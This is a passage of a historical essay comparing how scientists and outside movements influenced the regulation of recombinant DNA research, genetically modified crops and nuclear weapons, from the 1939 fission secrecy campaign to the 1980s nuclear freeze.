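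By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. Any regulator that followed the evidence would probably have dropped many of the restrictions. But a law would have been slower to amend, and might have kept a licensing body in place after the first fears faded.

### Rifkin's lawsuit and Europe's crops

The early guidelines had banned the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. NIH later allowed exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a test by scientists at the University of California. They had altered bacteria that normally help frost form on plants and wanted to spray them on a potato field. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had opposed genetic engineering since the 1970s, sued through his Foundation on Economic Trends.

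The case, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, rested on a procedural law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Rifkin therefore had to show only that NIH had not adequately studied the environmental effects, without proving that the bacteria were dangerous. A judge stopped the test in May 1984. In February 1985, a federal appeals court upheld that order because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria would spread, but it lifted a wider ban on approving other releases.

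The first sprayings took place in April 1987, after the Environmental Protection Agency had taken over much of the review. A lawsuit by outside critics, with little support from the technology's builders, had delayed an experiment by nearly three years and helped move oversight of field tests beyond NIH. It did not stop field testing, which soon became routine in the United States.

In Europe, outside criticism changed both the rules and what farmers grow. In 1990 the European Community adopted one directive on genetically modified organisms in laboratories and another on their release into the environment. After imports of modified soya began in 1996, campaigners, shoppers and supermarkets turned against the crops. The European Union approved no new modified crop from late 1998 until May 2004, and in 2003 it adopted strict labelling and tracing rules. Since 2015, member states have been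 able to ban cultivation without proving a hazard, and more than half have done so. For more than a decade, EU farmers have grown only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

The companies that made the crops opposed these restrictions, and so did many plant scientists. The European case is therefore strong evidence against the claim that outsiders need builders on their side. The campaigners were also lucky in their timing, because Europeans had a recent reason to distrust experts on food. Months before the soya arrived, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Campaigners also had a kind of power that was missing in the laboratory dispute, because shoppers could refuse to buy the product.

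Although the biologists of 1974 had first publicised the hazards, opposition in Germany, at least, began independently of the Berg letter. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that West German philosophers, sociologists and biologists were already criticising the new biology in the 1960s, partly because of the Nazi history of eugenics. The peace, anti-nuclear, ecology and feminist movements took up the issue of genetic engineering over the following two decades.

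Builders had more influence over Europe's laboratories. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, identify the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' body, as a key actor in guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. So in Europe, as in the United States, scientists led on laboratory safety and outsiders led on the release of organisms, a subject Asilomar had largely avoided.

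### Did restraint earn trust or keep control?

In an article quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Berg wrote that "restrictive national legislation was avoided" and that scientists benefited from their "forthrightness and prudent actions". Wright and Krimsky think the same events show that biologists defined the problem narrowly enough to keep control of it. The four most relevant historians of the dispute all took part in it. Berg organised Asilomar, Fredrickson ran NIH, Wright led the opposition in Ann Arbor and Krimsky sat on the Cambridge board.

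The order of events from 1971 to 1974 supports a favourable view of Berg's motives. He gave up his own experiment when no legislator was interested, and the moratorium drew attention to a hazard that the public could not otherwise have known about. Biologists who only wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to say nothing.

By 1975 the scientists' motives were mixed, as Berg later acknowledged. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes him recalling that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The lawyers' warnings, the narrow agenda and the neglected letter from Science for the People all fit Wright's and Krimsky's account. So does the Asilomar statement, which left nearly every decision to scientists and their funders.

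The evidence is weaker for Berg's claim that restraint earned the public's trust. According to Time, newspapers published scare headlines after Asilomar, and Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. Cambridge imposed its moratorium within two weeks of the NIH guidelines' release. If restraint did earn trust, it took years, and McElheny writes that officials also came to see biotechnology as an industry America could lose to Japan.

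The critics' account is also incomplete. Wright and Krimsky concentrate on the national struggle, where scientists did keep control. Scheffler points out that biologists had little power over local health rules once a city had passed them, and that companies soon accepted those rules. By the 1980s, the people with the most to gain from the technique were asking for predictable outside regulation.

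The disagreement is smaller if the periods are separated, because Berg is more convincing about the earlier one and Wright and Krimsky about the later one. In 1974 a strict law was very unlikely, so the moratorium and the first guidelines tightened restraints on the research. By 1977, with Kennedy's bill before the Senate, such a law was much more likely. Builders who then cited their own guidelines as a reason not to legislate were probably loosening the restraints the research would otherwise have faced.

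### What moved, and after whose action

| Change | Kind of outcome | Whose action came first | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some experiments, 1974–75 | Norms | Berg and his colleagues | Strong, with no rival pressure |
| Containment as a condition of NIH money, 1975–76 | Funding and regulation | The Asilomar scientists | Strong for the basic scheme, uncertain for its stricter parts |
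| Cambridge moratorium and ordinance, 1976–77 | Regulation | Dissenting biologists, then the mayor and the citizens' board | Strong, though the ordinance built on NIH's text |
| Failure of the federal bills, 1977–78 | Regulation | Scientists and universities | Moderate, because Congress was also divided |
| Looser NIH guidelines, from 1978 | Regulation and funding | Scientists | Strong, but new evidence also favoured the change |
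| Delay of the first field test, 1984–87 | Regulation | Rifkin | Strong, through a court order |
| European halt to new crop approvals, 1998–2004 | Regulation | Campaigners, consumers and national governments | Strong, with help from the beef scandal |

Funding changed less than the other two outcomes. NIH attached conditions to its grants, and universities had to pay for safer laboratories, but neither builders nor outsiders got the government to stop funding the field. Vellucci unsuccessfully asked Kennedy to have NIH withdraw its money from the research. Private investors then paid for a growing share of the work, which weakened the only sanction behind the builders' guidelines.

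The change in laboratory norms may have been the builders' most lasting achievement. Before the dispute, some molecular biologists handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug protecting their mouths. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both consider better physical safety one of Asilomar's most important consequences. The precautions also protected laboratory workers from ordinary microbes, so they were useful even though the feared epidemic never came.

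## Nuclear scientists without a mass movement, 1939 to 1954

Residents and environmental groups took up the issue of recombinant DNA within two years of the biologists' first warnings. Physicists who feared nuclear weapons went much longer without that kind of support. The American public did not know about the atomic bomb project until August 1945, and no mass movement against the bomb formed in the United States over the next nine years. The largest petition of the period, the Communist-backed Stockholm Appeal, began in March 1950, after the last of the five decisions that scientists tried to change. These years are therefore the closest thing to a test of builders acting almost alone, although the scientists had important help in 1946.

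| Attempt | Asked of | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission, 1939–40 | Physicists and journal editors | Withhold results that could help to build a bomb | Failed in 1939, succeeded in the US in 1940 |
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | The secretary of war and the president | No attack on Japan without warning | The US bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Domestic control, 1945–46 | Congress | Civilian control and freer research | A civilian commission with strict secrecy |
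| International control, 1944–48 | Allied leaders, then the United Nations | A world body to run dangerous atomic work | Deadlock |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The Atomic Energy Commission and the president | No crash programme | Truman ordered the work to go ahead |

### Keeping fission out of the journals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before the discovery that uranium nuclei could split. Splitting a nucleus with a neutron may release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes *k* more on average, the *n*th step of the chain produces *k*ⁿ fissions. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 2, the 80th step alone splits about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In early 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons a fission released,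 and Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer among themselves.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" In March 1939, days after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers. Leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The plan then depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris.

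Joliot refused to delay publication. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They might also lose funding for nuclear power research if others published first. Meanwhile, an American news release had wrongly claimed that a Washington laboratory had already made their discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

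Szilard's pact to withhold fission research from publication ended when one laboratory refused to join, whereas every biologist observed the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. But Szilard had no job when he proposed the pact, while Paul Berg's committee, which called for the moratorium, had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences.

In 1940 Szilard tried again, one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia eventually sided with Szilard. In June two Berkeley physicists published a result that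 was a step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order.

Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret may have mattered a great deal. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart cautiously suggests that Fermi's figure could have led them to a better approach. According to Hatz, however, Katja Grace's study of Szilard finds limited or ambiguous success at best.

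The builders had changed a norm without any public movement, but scientists accepted the change in large part because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The secrecy did nothing to slow the American bomb. In 1939 Szilard had worked with Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible, and the censorship protected the programme that followed.

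### Warnings before Hiroshima

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and many of the scientists had lost their main reason for building the bomb. At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project that built it, a committee of seven under James Franck wrote to the secretary of war's advisers. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whatever the prospects for international control of nuclear weapons. If nations could agree on control, an attack without warning would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, so it would be better to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If they could not agree, the United States should hide the bomb for as long as possible, because revealing it would start an arms race. The committee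 conceded that delay might backfire if the public would not pay for more research without a demonstration.

Their forecast was good. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the government already had a scientific advisory panel of Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to CERN Courier, scientists in the project's leadership, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised immediate military use. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore choose which scientists to follow instead of overruling them all.

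Szilard then tried a moral appeal. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition, which 69 colleagues also signed, is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the petition, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Its failure therefore does not show whether it would have persuaded Truman.

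The signers could not appeal to anyone else, because disclosing the project was a crime. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was already following Szilard, and that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard. Officials later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

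### The fight for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak publicly, and some soon opposed a War Department bill on atomic research. Introduced by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson on 3 October 1945, the bill would give a part-time commission sweeping powers over the research. Military officers could fill the commission's two full-time posts, and scientists who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis that draws heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's history *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), reports that the strongest opposition came from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who had worked under tighter secrecy than those at Los Alamos. They feared that the bill would damage research and convince other countries that the United States was preparing to bomb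 them.

Most of the scientists' wartime leaders supported the bill, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it in a telegram meant for the public. The dissenters went to Washington anyway, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, and won a second day of hearings. TIME's *The Guilty Men* described the House committee as "flooded with scientists' protests" as it began to overhaul the bill. The Truman administration started to withdraw its support for the bill in November, and the Senate never debated it.

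Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill in December. It gave a full-time civilian commission control of fissionable material and met the scientists' main objections. The scientists had also been teaching physics to members of McMahon's committee.

Letters supporting the new bill dwindled quickly after news broke in February 1946 that Canada had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union. Senator Arthur Vandenberg then proposed a military board that could involve itself in anything it considered relevant to defence. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff. Hogness and Vandenberg worked out a narrower version that limited the board to military uses of atomic energy.

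Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the scientists the civilian commission they wanted, but it also allowed the death penalty for deliberately leaking atomic secrets, while the harshest penalty in the bill they had defeated was thirty years in prison.

The scientists probably deserve most of the credit for stopping the first bill, since they objected early and provided most of the arguments against it. Others deserve at least as much credit for passing the second. McMahon sponsored it, Vandenberg's compromise answered the military's main complaint, and Truman's staff had told him that the first bill neglected peaceful uses. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, supporters of civilian control included the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations,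 a union federation. Religious organisations joined civic and labour groups in the National Committee on Atomic Information, which worked with the scientists to educate the public, but the clergy's effect on the law is harder to trace than the senators'. These organisations had a national membership that the few thousand physicists lacked, but they campaigned only for civilian control of the bomb, not against the bomb itself.

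### International control

The scientists most wanted an agreement among nations. Bohr had begun asking for one in 1944, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. In September of that year, the two leaders dismissed the idea.

After the war the scientists had much more influence on American proposals. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, 1946), written by five government consultants, including Oppenheimer, recommended that an international authority run all dangerous atomic activities itself. The consultants did not think that inspectors could reliably police uranium plants belonging to rival governments. If the authority alone could legally own such plants, any national plant would be evidence of a violation, and nobody would have to work out what its owners intended.

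Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and by spring 1948 the talks were deadlocked. Hatz cites one study that attributes the deadlock to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and another that emphasizes Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance.

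The scientists had greatly changed their own government's stated position, but they had no comparable access to Stalin, and Soviet physicists could not form a lobby. It is also unclear whether Truman would have given up the bomb if the Soviet Union had accepted, since the plan let him keep it through the early stages.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb and made the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", an urgent question. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its power has no obvious upper limit. The Atomic Energy Commission described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, in a report printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start a crash programme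 to develop it.

All eight members at the General Advisory Committee's October meeting advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes six of them, including Oppenheimer, as believing that the danger to humanity would "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had served on Franck's committee in 1945, but now wrote that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

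The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it complained that the country might be producing too little fissionable material. Its members were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, they had direct access to the Commission, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. On 31 January 1950, Truman nevertheless ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. This is the clearest case in the period of officials hearing a well-informed warning from builders and rejecting it, which counts against the credibility thesis.

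Truman could reject the committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb partly because other builders disagreed with it. Lawrence and Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since the war, lobbied for the weapon. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, its opponents could only delay it by some years. Critics could also cite the committee members' own record. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour of the bomb, pointed out in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that some of the same scientists had recommended fusion research in June 1945.

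Officials debated the hydrogen bomb mostly in secret, so the women's clubs and unions that had been the scientists' allies in 1946 had little chance to take part. McMahon, who had championed civilian control, now urged Truman to build the weapon. Twelve physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use it first, but not until four days after Truman's decision.

The Soviet test further weakened the scientists' position by making restraint look like surrender. By the usual account of the final meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ended the discussion within seven minutes. He could agree with the committee about the weapon's horrors and still decide that an enemy should not have it first. Supporters also had an answer to the moral objection. One document in the US State Department collection suggests that the United States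 could warn a city's inhabitants to leave before destroying it.

Refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb did not stop it either. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos during the war, at first declined to join the project but changed his mind after the Korean War began. Fermi also helped with the calculations. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to build the bomb, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably make one, according to Milestone Documents. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct.

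### The price of dissent

Scientists in the movement had been losing security clearances since 1947. The most prominent case was that of Edward Condon, an adviser to McMahon's committee. The House Un-American Activities Committee kept him under suspicion for years, although nobody proved anything against him. According to Drueding, the movement began to police its own statements, asking members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. By 1950 it had largely collapsed for lack of money and political support.

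In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, with Strauss now its chairman, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges covered his past Communist associations, false statements to security officers and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in April and May 1954, he testified that the committee had opposed the weapon in 1949 mainly because its existence would be harmful, rather than because it might not work. Teller said he would feel safer if public matters rested in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, and its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission upheld the decision 4–1, citing his character and associations. In 2022 the US Department of Energy voided the Commission's decision because the process had been flawed.

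The charges were mixed, so the hearing doesn't prove that the government punished Oppenheimer for his advice alone. But the board treated that advice as evidence against him, and other advisers could see the risk. Nuclear scientists needed a clearance to get the facts and discuss them with officials, so losing it ended their work as insiders. The threat of losing it also made other scientists' later silence a less reliable sign that they had no concerns. The hearing came four years after the committee lost in 1950, so it can't explain that defeat.

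### Why control of the bomb was easier to win than restraint

Civilian control did not require the government to give up any weapons. The 1946 Act made peaceful development subject to the "paramount objective" of defence, and the civilian commission built bombs in large numbers. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at 9 in 1946, 170 in 1949 and about 1,700 in 1954. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the Act settled who would make and keep the weapons but did not regulate their use. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military gained custody of most of the weapons. Even some veterans of the campaign were disappointed with the commission. In *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan describe a furious 1948 letter in which the physicist Louis Ridenour accused the commission's leaders of being afraid to upset conservatives in Congress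 and the armed forces.

Congress could also pass the Act without any foreign government's consent. An agreement to renounce the bomb needed Soviet cooperation, and after August 1949 Truman believed that a decision not to build a bigger one did too.

Disagreement among the builders explains less than it first appears to. In 1945 the most famous scientists publicly supported the May-Johnson bill, but their junior colleagues defeated it anyway. In 1949 every member at the advisory committee's meeting opposed a crash programme, but the committee lost. Disagreement did more harm when a few officials decided in private and needed only one respected scientist to support what they already preferred.

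The government's need for scientists' labour gave them more leverage over the Atomic Energy Act than over the weapons. In October 1945 Szilard and a colleague testified that the May-Johnson bill would keep young scientists out of atomic research, a serious threat to a government that wanted to keep its lead. By 1950, however, the government could find enough willing physicists for the hydrogen bomb even while others refused. The scientists' victory over the bill is also weaker evidence that disinterested warnings work, because they were partly defending their own working conditions.

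Officials seem to have objected to scientists' political judgement mainly when it conflicted with their own. In 1945 they accepted the scientific panel's advice to use the bomb, which was no more technical than Franck's advice to demonstrate it. This makes it less likely that they trusted physicists on how to organise research but not on how to fight a war, although that explanation would fit Cross's conditions for expert influence.

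The scientists won only one law in these years, and they won it when civic groups and senators joined them, as the combination thesis predicts. But the 1946 campaign's aim was also easier than stopping the hydrogen bomb, so its success cannot show whether the same allies would have stopped the bomb.

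## Nuclear scientists alongside mass movements, 1954 to 1991

In early 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific turned a dispute among officials and physicists into a public one. The bomb, called Bravo, exploded with about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, almost twice what the testers had expected. A military study published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) found that the explosion had contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of a crew member.

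From 1954 until the end of the Cold War, scientists who wanted limits on nuclear weapons often had a mass movement on their side. The two groups worked together in disputes over nuclear testing, missile defence and the arms race of the 1980s. They pressed governments at about the same time but seldom wanted exactly the same thing, so the best evidence of which group mattered more is in the details of what governments agreed to.

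### Fallout reaches the public

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone because it is chemically similar to calcium. When it falls on pasture, it reaches children through milk. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. In 2001 a US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

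Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, press coverage of his findings increased public outrage. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, an outside expert who had never worked on the bomb, began an appeal for an end to all testing, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. He presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 with more than 9,000 signatures from many countries.

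Some of the most persuasive measurements required no official data. In 1958, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth, eventually collecting about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The baby tooth survey is evidence that outsiders don't always have to rely on builders for the facts, because testing teeth required no security clearance.

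Mass organisations formed in response to the same fear. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) was founded in 1957 and became known for its newspaper advertisements. Women Strike for Peace began in November 1961, when tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's marches drew up to 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

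Private records show that officials worried about world opinion even before most of these groups existed. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower had his own ideas about arms control and was not inclined toward a test ban. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) concludes that American and foreign protest together led the administration to give testing top priority in arms talks.

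Eisenhower also needed scientists to tell him that a ban was practical. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Commission until 1958, and Pentagon officials argued that testing kept the United States ahead. But in March 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, found that stopping would preserve an American advantage, because the United States should lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a ban, except for small underground explosions.

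That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. The Soviet Union had already announced its own halt in March, which put pressure on him that didn't come from scientists or marchers. All three countries paused testing from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed.

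### Why underground tests stayed legal

A treaty to make the pause permanent failed because underground explosions can look like small earthquakes. American negotiators usually asked to inspect 20 suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory, a fifth of those they expected to be unable to identify. That implies about 100 unidentified tremors. If inspectors choose *m* of *n* tremors at random, and a government has hidden *k* tests among them, the chance of inspecting at least one test is about

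1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*.

With 20 inspections, a country that held one secret test would run a 20% risk of having it inspected, and a country that held five would run a 67% risk of having at least one inspected. With three inspections, the most that the Soviet Union usually offered, the risks are 3% and 14%. The risks depend as much on the number of unidentified tremors as on the number of inspections. If there had been 50 such tremors instead of 100, ten inspections would have been as good as 20.

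After the American tests in autumn 1958, a preliminary Air Force analysis suggested that earthquakes would be much harder to distinguish from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. Eisenhower's science advisers announced the main finding in January 1959. The Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years. Edward Teller, who then directed a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, also said that a cheating government could muffle its explosions. Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

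Not all weapons scientists shared Teller's enthusiasm for testing. Using British archives, Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that Britain was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it.

The eventual compromise came from the weapons establishment. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Commission, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground. Dulles thought this politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for giving up on a full ban. Eisenhower offered a similar plan three months later, and Khrushchev rejected it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, they settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United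 States signed it on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty only on conditions that included continued testing.

Protesters and Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, but the treaty banned only those that put strontium-90 in milk and allowed the underground tests the weapons laboratories needed. Documents from the Kennedy administration point to another motive for the treaty, stopping more countries, above all China, from acquiring the bomb. But that aim called for a complete ban, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would achieve it. Public fear of fallout better explains why a partial treaty was worth signing. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty to Women Strike for Peace,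 SANE and Pauling, rather than to arms controllers inside the government. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so his account went against his own interest.

The treaty hardly slowed testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American tests and 715 Soviet ones, and about two-thirds of each total (683 and 494) came after 1963. Governments worldwide carried out 550 tests in the 1970s, compared with 291 in the 1950s, according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology*. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents that underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders. Still, the three signatories had stopped the largest source of fallout, and the higher cost of testing underground may have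 discouraged other countries from building bombs.

Most of the protest ended once the fallout stopped. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes very low public involvement with the issue of nuclear weapons from the treaty until the late 1970s. The movement had been strong while its supporters felt personally at risk, but it weakened when the arms race continued out of public view.

### Missile defence and the suburbs

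The main exception was a dispute over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming warheads. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced an ABM system called Sentinel, whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads. It would have had 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii, according to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992).

Physicists who had advised the government on weapons thought such a system would be easy to defeat. Bethe and Richard Garwin, another hydrogen bomb designer, explained why in *Scientific American* in 1968. An attacker can send cheap decoys along with its warheads. In an invented example, if 20 warheads arrive among 180 decoys that look the same, and the defender has 100 interceptors that never miss, the defender destroys ten warheads on average and ten get through. With another 180 decoys, about 15 get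 through. The critics also expected each side to answer the other's defences by building more missiles, so both would spend more and be no safer.

When the army looked for missile sites near Chicago, Boston, Seattle and other cities, residents who had taken little interest in nuclear strategy protested against having nuclear missiles nearby. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory helped residents around Chicago to organise and explained what might happen in an accident.

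In early 1969 the new Nixon administration stopped work on Sentinel and replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same components but mainly to protect missile silos in thinly populated states. Moving the sites met the residents' main demand but didn't resolve the scientists' doubts about the equipment, so the residents probably deserve most of the credit for the change. The move also removed much of their reason to keep protesting.

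The scientists continued to argue their case in Congress, where hearings gave them a public audience that their predecessors had lacked in the hydrogen bomb decision. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such subjects opposed it. Adler cites a study that praises the witnesses for separating technical questions from matters of judgement. The scientists nearly persuaded the Senate to refuse a president a major weapon, but an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie on 6 August 1969.

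They got much of what they wanted by another route in 1972, when the ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each. Adler traces the treaty's central idea, that defending cities could make nuclear war more likely, to American physicists and strategists who worked it out in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Some of them explained it to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers that Rotblat and others had started in 1957. Two American scientists presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the 1964 Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India. A smaller Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. Stix and Maas attribute the experts' success to their agreement on concrete goals and their links with officials and Soviet scientists.

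Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler lists fear of America's technological lead, a wish to lock in rough equality between the two countries, and hope of saving money. Nixon could also offer to limit Safeguard in exchange for Soviet limits, so the scientists' defeat in 1969 may have helped produce the treaty. The treaty didn't stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile, which multiplied the number of weapons. The United States opened its only Safeguard base in 1975, shut it within months, and withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

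### The freeze and the refusal of missile defence money

Protest revived in the late 1970s and grew quickly after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Randall Forsberg, who ran a small defence research institute, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to explain and didn't require either side to move first. On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched to or gathered in New York's Central Park in support of the freeze, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

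The freeze never became policy, but Knopf, who had been active in the campaign as a student, concludes that it made Reagan open arms talks sooner than he had intended. Reagan had wanted to complete a large modernisation of American weapons first. Knopf finds that protesters had little influence over the details once negotiations began, though they could help a president win Senate approval for a finished treaty. This matches what Amenta and colleagues found in domestic lawmaking.

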